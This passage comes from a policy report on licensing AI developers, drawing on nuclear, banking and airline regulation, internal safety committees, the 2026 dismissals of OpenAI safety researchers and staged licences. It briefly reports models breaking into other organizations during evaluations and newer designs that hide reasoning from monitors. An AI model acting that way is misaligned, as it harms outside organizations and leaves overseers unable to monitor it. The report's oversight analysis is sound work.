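| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings tagged with an underlying cause | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Errors by staff that led to an event | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
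| Impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

A correlation of −1 would mean that problems fell in exact step as the score rose, and 0 would mean no relation. Thirteen of the 22 correlations for the overall score were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The significant ones ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture scores accounted for 7 to 21 percent of the differences between sites on those measures.

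That relation is real but a weak guide to any single plant. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.37 would mean that a site in the lower half for culture had about a 62 percent chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A licensing body that refused licenses based on such a score would be wrong about many companies.

Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey permits no conclusion about cause, and they recommend repeating it over successive years. A weak culture may lead to shutdowns, but a year of shutdowns may also demoralize the staff, who then rate their managers lower. A rich owner might improve both performance and survey ratings by paying for good equipment and keeping employees content. Some of the performance measures already depend on judgments about culture, because they include findings that inspectors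 had attributed to a cultural weakness.

The detailed results are a warning to anyone designing a questionnaire. Nearly everyone agreed strongly with statements about their own responsibility for safety (an average of 6.54 out of 7), and these answers were the poorest guide to performance. Workplace accident figures, which companies like to advertise, were not significantly related to the overall score in either year. Morrow and colleagues also report that no established threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

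Earlier reviews that pooled studies from many industries found relations of similar size. Of those Morrow and colleagues cite, one found an average correlation of −0.24 between safety climate (staff perceptions of how much their employer values safety) and injuries across 11 studies, and another found a correlation of −0.39 between safety climate and safety outcomes across six. A five-year study found only an indirect link between safety climate and accidents. Climate influenced how safely people behaved, and that behavior predicted accidents the following year.

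The British regulator, ONR, has since paid for a better instrument. In *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, Shaw (2023), an ONR inspector, describes a questionnaire that researchers in Manchester built and tested on 3,480 people in 15 of the 17 organizations that run Britain's nuclear sites. Organizations that ONR inspectors rated highly for safety scored better on all six parts of the measure than those they rated poorly. This checks the measure against inspectors' opinions, not against events. The same employees rated their employers' culture and safety performance, so a generally cheerful person would raise both ratings.

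Shaw recommends using the tool as a diagnostic alongside other evidence. In his results, staff rated their line managers 4.28 out of 5 for acting in line with what they said, and their senior leaders 3.40. An inspector who saw that gap in one company would know to spend more time with its executives.

He also warns that the questionnaire may be inaccurate in another industry unless researchers test it there first. Testing it in AI would be difficult because there are only about five frontier developers to compare. With so few, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.88 to be statistically significant, about twice the largest that Morrow and colleagues found for their overall score. Researchers could instead compare teams inside each company and match repeated surveys with each team's incidents, if the companies recorded incidents in the same way. Until someone does this, a licensing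 body can reasonably use survey scores to choose where to inspect, but it has no basis for setting a pass mark.

### What outsiders have learned about AI developers

No inspector has yet examined an AI developer in this way. The nearest equivalent is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern governance and accountability. The grades for that domain can be compared with those in the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

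| Company | Governance and accountability, December 2025 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C− |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not assessed | F |

The reviewers worked from published material and a voluntary questionnaire. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire, and they received four of the five lowest grades for governance. Those grades may reflect bad management or only missing answers, and the reviewers had no power to find out which. A licensing body could demand documents and treat a refusal as a breach.

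Outsiders still learned some things that matter to a licensing decision. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risky models. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A year earlier, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) reported that OpenAI was the only assessed company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after the press exposed restrictive terms. The 2026 reviewers concluded that leaders' public statements are an unreliable guide to what their companies do.

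Letter grades can also hide the most important fact. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, even though it dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate and the reviewers criticized it for doing so. The grade covers four indicators, and the panel members apply their own weights and keep their individual marks confidential, so a reader cannot see how much dropping the pledge counted. A licensing body would have to record the commitment to pause separately, since better documentation cannot make up for losing it.

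The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and published in July. OpenAI led the risk assessment category, partly because of its broad set of evaluations. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations during evaluations. OpenAI's grade was only a C+, and the reviewers had not claimed that its tests were secure. They could judge only how many tests the company ran and who took part, because outsiders could not see how staff set up a test environment or who monitored it.

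Disclosure laws will add to the published record. Ziosi and colleagues present California's SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy, and say that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess. Company frameworks and incident reports provide only part of the evidence an inspector would want, because they contain little about meetings, workloads or what staff would say in private.

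Evaluators working inside the companies with "employee-like access", as Amodei proposes, could fill some of that gap. An evaluator who spent months there would see ordinary meetings, and people would gradually stop acting differently around her. She might also grow fond of her colleagues, or fear that a harsh report would end the arrangement. Her main job would be testing models, so her contract would have to let her report on management as well. The licensing body could ask her for dated notes of what she saw, then have its own inspectors check a sample against the company's records.

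## Testing whether internal challenge works

An inspector can learn what staff think about safety from interviews and records, but she also has to find out what happens when one of them objects to something managers want to do. British nuclear licensees have to run a formal process for advice and disagreement, and the regulator receives its results within days.

### The nuclear safety committee

Licence Condition 13 requires every licensee to have a nuclear safety committee that advises it. Other license conditions require the licensee to refer certain matters to the committee, and it can refer anything else it likes. ONR can also require it to refer specified documents or any matter on the site that affects safety, so a licensee can't keep an awkward subject from its committee once ONR knows about it.

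The committee needs at least seven members, including one who is independent of the licensee's operation. A meeting counts only if five members attend, one of them independent. The licensee may form the committee only after ONR approves its terms of reference. The members together must be qualified to advise "authoritatively and, so far as is reasonably practicable, independently". They can advise only at a proper meeting, so a manager can't rush an approval by phoning two friendly members. Urgent proposals may follow a quicker procedure, but only one that the committee has already considered and ONR has already approved.

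Within 14 days of each meeting, the licensee sends ONR a full record of what the committee discussed and advised. The licensee may reject the advice, but it must tell ONR as soon as practicable that it intends to, and why. An executive who wants to overrule the committee therefore has to justify the decision in writing to a regulator that can shut down the plant, and many would probably change the plan instead.

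The condition's minimum of one independent member out of seven is low. Members who know that the regulator will read the record may choose their words carefully. A proposal may also reach them only after months of work, when it is harder to refuse.

### Assurance inside the licensee

ONR's guide for inspectors on nuclear safety advice and challenge therefore covers more than the committee. British licensees also have specialists who review safety cases written by others. A separate team, often called the internal regulator, inspects the company's work and reports to senior people outside the plant's chain of command. Its inspectors see ordinary shifts that ONR's inspectors never attend.

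Banks and other large companies often organize the same functions as "three lines of defence". Jonas Schuett, a co-author of *From Principles to Rules*, has proposed the model for AI developers. The first line is the people who create a risk and manage it day to day, such as the team training a model. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who question the first line's decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board. Schuett has also argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function.

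A company can have all three lines and still get no real challenge, for instance if everyone in them holds shares whose value depends on the next launch. The inspector should ask who appoints the head of each line, sets her pay, and could dismiss her. If the answer is always the research director, the second and third lines are not independent of the first.

### What the largest developers have

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety committee of three outside directors and six employees, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024). The committee had enough members for Condition 13, and the outside directors might have counted as independent. But Altman would have been advising on his own launches, and ONR could have objected to his membership.

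By November 2025 the committee had four members and an outside chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Zimo's *On može zaustaviti AI*, a Croatian article based on an Associated Press interview, reports that the committee can ask for a release to be delayed until the company meets safety requirements. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had made his oversight a key condition of OpenAI's new corporate structure, which gives him access to all its safety information and the right to attend the for-profit company's board meetings. This arrangement comes closer to Condition 13 than anything in American AI legislation, though a licensing body could also demand to know whether the committee had ever asked for a delay.

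OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose advice its leaders can override, and a Mission Advisory Council. Its second line has been unsettled. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former head of mission alignment. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) relays a report, which OpenAI denied, that the company had divided the preparedness team's work on biological and cyber risks among senior staff elsewhere. If the report was right, the people who judge those risks may now work in the teams they are judging.

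The 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of it and let staff report breaches to that officer anonymously. Google DeepMind's framework refers decisions to internal councils, although outside reviewers could not tell which of them can halt a deployment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has narrowed the differences in internal reporting by requiring large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief officers and directors on the reports each quarter.

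These documents establish who may object and to whom. A licensing body would have to find out whether anyone objects and what consequences they face for it.

### Tracing objections through release decisions

The inspector can start by listing the company's decisions to train a covered model, use it internally or release it. She should build the list from deployment and computing logs, because a company could hide a dispute by leaving the decision out of its own register. For example, if the logs show 60 decisions in a year, she could draw 20 at random.

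For each decision, the assessor looks for objections in committee minutes, drafts of evaluation reports, messages and refused sign-offs. She also asks two people who worked on the model, separately, whether anyone disagreed. She then checks whether someone with authority accepted each objection or rejected it with reasons that address the point. An objection counts as suppressed if the decision record omits it or nobody with authority answered it. A withdrawn objection needs a closer look, since the objector may have changed her mind or given in to pressure from her manager.

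If none of the 20 decisions contains a suppressed objection, the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 14 percent of all decisions do. At a rate of 14 percent, a random sample of 20 would still include no such decisions about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

| Decisions sampled, none with a suppressed objection | 95 percent upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
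| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The table treats the company's decisions as a very large pool. If the company made only 60 decisions in the year, the bound is tighter, but six of them, or 10 percent, could still involve a suppressed objection. The table also assumes that the inspector recognizes every suppressed objection in her sample. If she would notice only half, the 14 percent bound becomes 28 percent. She may notice fewer than half, because people who have been silenced often leave little on paper.

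She should therefore add decisions chosen for their risk, such as the year's most capable release and any launch that went ahead within days of a bad test result. She must leave these out of the percentage, because she did not choose them at random. They may still matter more. If even one engineer's warning about a dangerous model disappeared from the file, that is a serious finding whatever the rate is.

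Afterward the inspector checks the objectors' pay, performance ratings, assignments and departures over the following year or two. The record of the decision will show the objection and the reply, but not what happened to the objectors later. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called this "absolutely false".

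Statistics are of limited use here because the numbers are small. Suppose 12 people objected during the year and three of them left, while 15 percent of comparable staff leave in a normal year. Three or more departures would happen about a quarter of the time even if objecting made no difference. The inspector therefore has to read the individual files and compare each objector's ratings before and after the objection with those of colleagues in the same job.

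### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story that day, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. The Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), also credits the Journal with the first report.

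All three had pressed the company about safety. Korbak was its main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, and he had argued internally that METR would get too little access. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Most current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which staff can read for signs of misbehavior, but some newer designs write down less. In August Balesni circulated a proposal against such designs and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a late-October Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. He says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the subject with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and that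 he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt.

On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later they were no longer at the company.

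Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information.

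OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Its October 9 statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not its only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

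On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the recommendations. Under a rule like Condition 13, the licensing body could have required the company to have its safety committee discuss the letter, and would have received the record of the discussion within 14 days.

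The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut ties with METR, but on November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI declines to confirm. If an employee tells Apollo about a suppressed warning, it may therefore never be published, so a licensing body would need its own confidential route to staff.

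### What would settle the dispute

The order of events fits both accounts. The Information's article and the researchers' criticism both came before the investigation, so OpenAI could have been investigating a real leak or using it as a pretext. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of the company's record. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says that this was a pretext for punishing him after he took security concerns to the board, and that he had shared only a harmless document with three outside researchers. The company's record is a reason to investigate, but it can't show what the three researchers did in 2026.

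Most of the evidence that could decide the matter is in OpenAI's files.

| Disputed point | Records to examine | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What left the company | Each item shared, with its date and recipient | A secret that nobody had cleared for sharing | Only material that managers had cleared |
| Rules on outside contact | Policies in force that summer; Balesni's authorization | A clear ban that staff knew about | No clear rule, or managers who used Signal for similar work |
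| The executive's email | Access logs; Wang's request to remove access | Repeated opening of messages she had no reason to read | One mistake, reported at once |
| Treatment of others | Outcomes for the other people investigators called in | The same penalty for the same conduct | Milder penalties for staff who had not criticized the company |
| Motive | Messages among the people who made the decision | Discussion of the breach alone | Complaints about the three's advocacy or their contact with METR |

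The comparison with other employees may be the most useful, because the company could have found a real breach and still have punished these three more harshly than it would have punished anyone else. Balesni himself has offered a more innocent explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If he is right, OpenAI handled the disciplinary process poorly but did not retaliate.

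If the Signal messages disappeared from both phones, nobody can prove what they contained, and the inspector should not treat the deletion as proof of guilt. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. OpenAI also has a fair reason not to publish its evidence, which might reveal the secret it says it was protecting. A licensing body that could read the files in confidence would remove that obstacle.

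A court could also decide some of these questions. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for catastrophic risk who report a serious danger. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to an outside nonprofit such as METR, so an employee dismissed only for talking to evaluators might have no claim.

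A license condition could fill part of this gap:

> Illustration 7. The licensee shall have a written rule on what staff may share with outside evaluators, and how. If it dismisses, demotes or suspends anyone who has recorded a safety objection or worked with an evaluator in the past 12 months, it shall send the licensing body its written reasons within five working days and preserve the evidence.

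The condition would not stop a company from dismissing someone who had leaked its secrets. A poor performer who expected to lose his job might record an objection to protect himself, so the inspector should compare its date with the date of his first bad review. Anthropic already has a rule of the first kind. In October it gave METR employee-like access and told staff to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures. Balesni's warnings were about architecture, so a researcher at Anthropic with the same worry could not discuss the details with METR either. The exception is understandable, since rivals would pay a great deal for those designs.

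### High and low complaint counts

Wang expects the dismissals to make employees too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, and Korbak says that former colleagues are already afraid to raise safety concerns. If they are right, OpenAI will receive fewer complaints next year, and the drop would look like progress.

The number of complaints, like the number of incident reports, depends on how willing staff are to speak up as well as on how much is going wrong. If staff at one company report eight of its ten problems and staff at another report eight of its 40, both companies record eight complaints. A high count can also follow a training course that told people about the complaints channel, or come from one persistent employee.

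An inspector can roughly separate the two factors by checking how many problems in the monitoring logs staff had also reported. If staff reported six of ten, the reporting rate is about 60 percent, and eight complaints suggest about 13 problems in all. With only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, so there might be as few as nine problems or as many as 30. The method also overstates the reporting rate if the logs catch mainly obvious problems, which staff are more likely to report.

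An inspector can more easily interpret where complaints go. An engineer who raises a concern with her manager shows some trust in the company. If she writes to the regulator instead, she may have lost that trust. Morrow and colleagues found that American nuclear sites with better culture scores in 2010 drew fewer safety allegations to the NRC the next year, although the relation was modest. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where managers had mistreated employees who raised concerns, workers took their complaints to the NRC. If internal reports fall while outside ones rise, the inspector should ask the people who used to complain internally why they stopped.

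## Licensing a new or fast-growing developer without a track record

Most of the tests described so far rely on a developer's past conduct. An inspector samples last year's release decisions, reads old messages and checks what became of the people who objected. A company founded last spring may never have made a decision about a covered model or had an incident or complaint, and its file would then look as clean as an excellent company's.

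Fast growth causes a similar problem, because the developer's record then partly reflects staff who are no longer typical. Suppose a developer grows from 400 staff to 1,600 in 18 months. Even if nobody leaves, three quarters of the staff are newcomers with less than 18 months' service. If 80 percent of the original staff would report their own mistakes but only 40 percent of the newcomers would, the company-wide rate is now 50 percent. A staff survey taken before the growth would still show 80 percent. If 100 of the original staff leave and are replaced, the share of newcomers rises to 81 percent. With one manager for every eight people, the company also needs 150 more managers, and it has to promote them quickly or hire them from places with other habits.

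A short record is weak evidence of safety, even when the staff stay the same. A company that averaged two serious incidents a year, at random times, would still have about a 5 percent chance of going 18 months without one (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). So 18 months without a serious incident rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above two a year. Ten such years would rule out rates above 0.3 a year, but no developer has been training models as capable as today's for nearly that long.

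### How ONR assesses a company that has built nothing

A company that applies to build a nuclear power station in Britain may have been set up only for that purpose and, like a new AI developer, have no operating record. When it applies, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects it to have a core team that can deal with regulators, and credible plans for acquiring the rest of the people and skills a licensee needs before ONR grants the licence.

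The applicant describes its approach in a safety management prospectus, a strategic document that covers its safety policy, structure, governance, management systems and staffing. An inspector can compare an established company's prospectus with how the company works, but a new company's prospectus mostly describes plans, so ONR needs other ways to test it.

One of them is the order in which the company must put its arrangements in place. Arrangements for eight of the 36 licence conditions must be complete when it applies. Those eight cover definitions, records, training, authorized staff, the nuclear safety committee, safety documents, management systems and organizational capability. Other arrangements must be in place when ONR grants the licence, and the rest can wait until the company is about to commission or operate the plant. The company therefore has to be able to train its people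 and challenge its own plans years before it has any nuclear fuel.

A new company also buys much of its expertise, so ONR checks that it can judge the work it pays for. The company needs a design authority, a group on its staff that understands the plant's design and controls every change to it. The reactor's designer can support this group, but the company must have a way to transfer the designer's knowledge to its own people.

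The nearest substitute for a track record is shadow working, ONR's term for a period before the licence when the applicant follows its own arrangements as if it already held one. ONR wants this period to be long enough for the company to find faults, correct them and try again. A new company usually needs the most shadow working. Once licensed, the company still needs ONR's agreement at hold points before it pours the first safety-related concrete, brings in fuel or starts the reactor.

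### Hinkley Point C, 2012

NNB GenCo, a subsidiary of EDF Energy, received a licence for Hinkley Point C in late November 2012. World Nuclear News' *First site licence for UK new build* reports that it was the first for a new British nuclear power station in 25 years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had spent more than three years, and the equivalent of 6,000 days' work, on the applicant, according to Modern Power Systems.

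ONR's *NNB GenCo Organisational Capability Arrangements* (2012) found that some of the company's arrangements were still evolving or had seen only limited use. The inspector nevertheless recommended the licence, partly because of the staff's attitudes, the board's support and a "strong forward momentum" toward fixing what remained. ONR noted that the company had scheduled a self-assessment for December 2012 and an independent one for 2013, so both came after the licence.

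ONR's impression of the company's momentum could have been wrong, but the hold points limited the harm a mistake could do. The company's safety report was not good enough to justify pouring concrete for the nuclear island (the buildings around the reactor), and the company planned a major revision before asking for consent. The Chief Nuclear Inspector, Mike Weightman, stressed that the licence was not permission to start safety-related construction. Builders poured the first concrete for the first reactor's base in December 2018, six years after ONR granted the licence.

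### Sizewell C, 2020 to 2024

Sizewell C, on the Suffolk coast, is a near copy of Hinkley Point C. The applicant, now Sizewell C Ltd, applied for a license on June 30, 2020 and began shadow working in early 2022. About 250 people worked on the project then, and the company planned to have about 450 by the end of the year. ONR refused the license in 2022 and granted it in 2024.

| What ONR found lacking | When | How the company cured it |
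|---|---|---|
| Executives had no clear, shared understanding of the business model | February 2021 | It hired directors for safety, technical and commercial matters, and the board approved an operating model; ONR closed the issue in July 2021 |
| A holding company controlled key safety and security policies | December 2021 | A new shareholders' agreement in November 2022 gave the applicant control |
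| The applicant did not own the land | 2022 assessment | It acquired the land on March 25, 2024 |
| The quality team was short of people, which delayed planned work | After the 2022 assessment | It resolved two formal issues to ONR's satisfaction |
| The company did not periodically review whether staff were still competent | October 2023 | It resolved this and two other training issues |

The holding company was the main organizational obstacle to licensing Sizewell C. The investors had set it up to look after their money, but their agreement also gave it control over policies that the licensee would be legally responsible for. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a licensee to be the "controlling mind" of its site, and feared that the holding company would have undue influence over the licensee's board. The company could not change the agreement until the government decided whether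 to invest, so it sent ONR a letter with seven commitments. ONR accepted the plan but still withheld the licence, as its *Progress update Sizewell C site licence* announced in July 2022.

The judgment on safety culture was the opposite, and it rested on much thinner evidence. ONR's *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) examined whether staff knew, understood and applied the company's values. The inspectors read a culture strategy that a committee had approved only that March, along with training slides and staff surveys. They interviewed five people, all in leadership positions, and heard the safety messages that opened company meetings. The values came from Hinkley Point C, and the company did not plan to recruit a culture lead until after the main investment decision, which it expected in 2024.

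Inspectors concluded that the company's safety culture work was sufficient for a licence because the company planned no significant safety-related activity before the licensing decision. That is a reasonable basis for letting a company proceed to the next hold point, but it would be a weak one for letting it run a reactor, because managers tend to see their organization's culture more favorably than their staff do. The inspectors did record some problems, including long hours and a steady fall in satisfaction with workload.

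Checks on particular skills revealed more. Each post that required an understanding of contractors' work had its own training requirement, and the company's records listed only 19 of the 35 people in these posts as competent. Five were past their six-month deadline. Inspectors interviewed staff and found that some listed as untrained had taken the course and could describe it. The company had problems with both its training and its records, and a statement of values would not have revealed either.

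When ONR reassessed Sizewell C Limited in late 2023, it concentrated on what had changed. According to ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024), inspectors observed the board, the audit and risk committee and a performance review, and interviewed senior people. They accepted that the board's skills were adequate partly because of a self-assessment that the company's human resources director had moderated.

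In 2022 the company had promised to employ its key staff directly instead of borrowing them from EDF, but by January 2024 only its two managing directors had transferred. It now aimed to move the core safety staff by April 2025. ONR accepted the delay because the company had started the transfers and the staff were available on secondment in the meantime. In its *Proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024), ONR also accepted the government's new majority ownership of the holding company, provided that the licensee's board was competent and kept control of safety. The licence took effect on May 7, 2024, according to Sizewell C (2024).

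ONR refused the licence because of a contract and a land title, which anyone could read, rather than safety culture, which its inspectors had to infer. An AI licensing body could sensibly treat a new company the same way, refusing on facts it can document and using limits and later checks for what it has to infer.

### Staged entry for banks and airlines

Since 2013, Britain has let new banks start small. A new bank can begin with an optional mobilization stage, in which the regulators authorize it but usually cap its total deposits at £50,000. It has about 12 months to raise its remaining capital, finish its computer systems and hire the rest of its staff, and then applies to have the cap lifted. Having a license makes investors and suppliers more willing to commit, and the cap means that a failure at this stage would hurt few depositors.

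The stage can also hold back a company that has already grown large. Revolut had more than 9 million British customers for its payment services when it received a restricted banking license in July 2024, and was still restricted more than a year later.

The FAA licenses a new American airline only at the end of a five-phase process: preapplication, formal application, assessment of its manuals and other designs, assessment of its performance, and certification. During the performance phase, inspectors watch the company do the work. Cabin crew must get half the required floor-level exits ready for an evacuation within 15 seconds. The airline also normally flies at least 50 hours of proving flights, without paying passengers, for each type of aircraft new to it.

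The Department of Transportation separately decides whether the airline is fit to operate. It reviews the airline's finances, its managers' competence and its disposition to comply with the law. Since a new airline has no compliance history, the department looks at the histories of its owners and managers.

| | New British bank | New American airline |
|---|---|---|
| Permission at the start | License with a deposit cap | None until certification |
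| How it shows readiness | Completes capital, systems and staffing | Demonstrates its procedures to inspectors |
| What limits harm meanwhile | Very few deposits | No paying passengers |
| How it moves on | Regulators lift the cap | FAA certifies it, after the fitness decision |

The airline procedure gives better evidence of behavior, because a company can write a good evacuation manual and still have a slow crew. The bank procedure lets the company build up while the regulator already has legal power over it. An AI license could use both, but limiting customers would not contain the risk as well as limiting deposits does for a bank. The OpenAI model involved in the attack on Hugging Face had no outside customers. A staged AI license therefore has to limit how capable the model is, who inside the company can use it and what it can connect to.

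### A staged license for an AI developer

This design is an illustration, like the conditions in earlier sections, and its numbers are starting points.

| Stage | What the company may do | Evidence due before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, no license | Train and use models below the licensing threshold | Management prospectus, baseline and stopping rule; six months of shadow working on smaller models; a practice run that staff halt on request |
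| Provisional license | Train one covered model up to an agreed capability; 50 named staff may use it, with no connection to outside networks | All baseline posts for this stage filled; staff find and escalate faults that the licensing body has planted; a written answer to every recorded objection |
| Internal license | Use the model across the company; offer it to 1,000 outside testers on the company's own servers | Review of a random sample of decisions; interviews with safety staff; proof that staff can withdraw the model from testers |
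| Full license | Release models to the public; publishing a model for download still needs separate agreement | Repeat checks after rapid growth |

The preparation stage matters most. A nuclear company can learn to manage itself while there is no fuel on the site, but an AI developer may create a hazard during its first large training run, so it should first practice on models too weak to need a license. During shadow working, the inspector could have the person on duty stop a small model's training run and then ask the research director how he would have reacted if the run had been the company's most important one.

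At the provisional stage, the licensing body could plant a fault without telling the company when. For example, a test account might try to copy part of the model at three in the morning, and an inspector would record how long it took for someone to notice and whom that person called. Because a single quick response could be luck, the inspector might plant ten faults over six months. Catching nine of them would provide some measurable evidence of the company's capability, even if it were only a year old.

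A company should not advance to the next stage just because time has passed or because it has written a good document. Each licensed stage should last at least six months, because a company can behave well for a few months while it waits for permission. Each should also have a time limit, so that a company cannot operate indefinitely on a provisional license it has never shown it deserves.

> Illustration 8. The licensee shall stay within the limits of its stage and shall not enter the next stage until the licensing body agrees in writing. If the licensee has not qualified within 18 months, the stage expires unless the licensing body extends it and states its reasons.

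A company might pass every stage with 400 staff and then grow to 1,600. A second condition would deal with that:

> Illustration 9. If more than half the people in baseline posts have held them for less than a year, the licensee shall repeat the demonstrations for its current stage within three months. It shall not train a more capable model until it passes.

The condition counts time in the post because a company could otherwise satisfy it by moving long-serving product engineers into safety jobs. It would also catch a company that had not grown but had lost most of its safety staff to a rival. The condition might discourage managers from expanding a safety team quickly, so the licensing body could exempt additions that leave the experienced staff in place.

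### Two applicants

Safe Superintelligence is a clear example of a developer without a track record. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, and the company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That September, Reuters reported that it had ten employees, had raised $1 billion, and spent hours vetting candidates for good character. It later raised another $2 billion.

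A license required only at release might come too late for a new developer, whereas the license's provisional stage would apply from its first covered training run. The main difficulty would be the company's size. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts flexible staffing and more outside support at small, low-risk sites such as research reactors, but a 20-person company with a very capable model would not be low-risk. Staffing one monitoring desk around the clock would take more than a quarter of its employees. The company could hire a monitoring firm, as long as someone on its own staff could judge that firm's work. Otherwise, it should stay below the licensing threshold until it has grown.

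xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, has the opposite problem. It grew quickly and has a record, some of it bad. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization and had got around its review process, and it promised new checks and a monitoring team on duty at all hours. That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI said that the faulty update had been active for 16 hours.

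An inspector would ask whether the promised team existed by July, when it saw the posts, and whether it could have withdrawn the update itself. But the answers would describe xAI as it was then. By February 2026, about half of its 12 founders had left and SpaceX had bought the company. The Future of Life Institute's doubts that summer about xAI's safety team are more recent, but they are based only on published material.

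Because Musk runs SpaceX too, the licensing body would also face the question that delayed Sizewell C. Before assessing culture, it would have to establish which company was applying, whether that company had its own board, and whether the parent could overrule a decision to halt a model. If so, the parent should change the agreement or apply for the license itself. The licensing body should then use xAI's record to guide its tests. It could plant a fault in Grok's instructions and see whether the review process now caught it.

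### Newcomers, founders and incumbents

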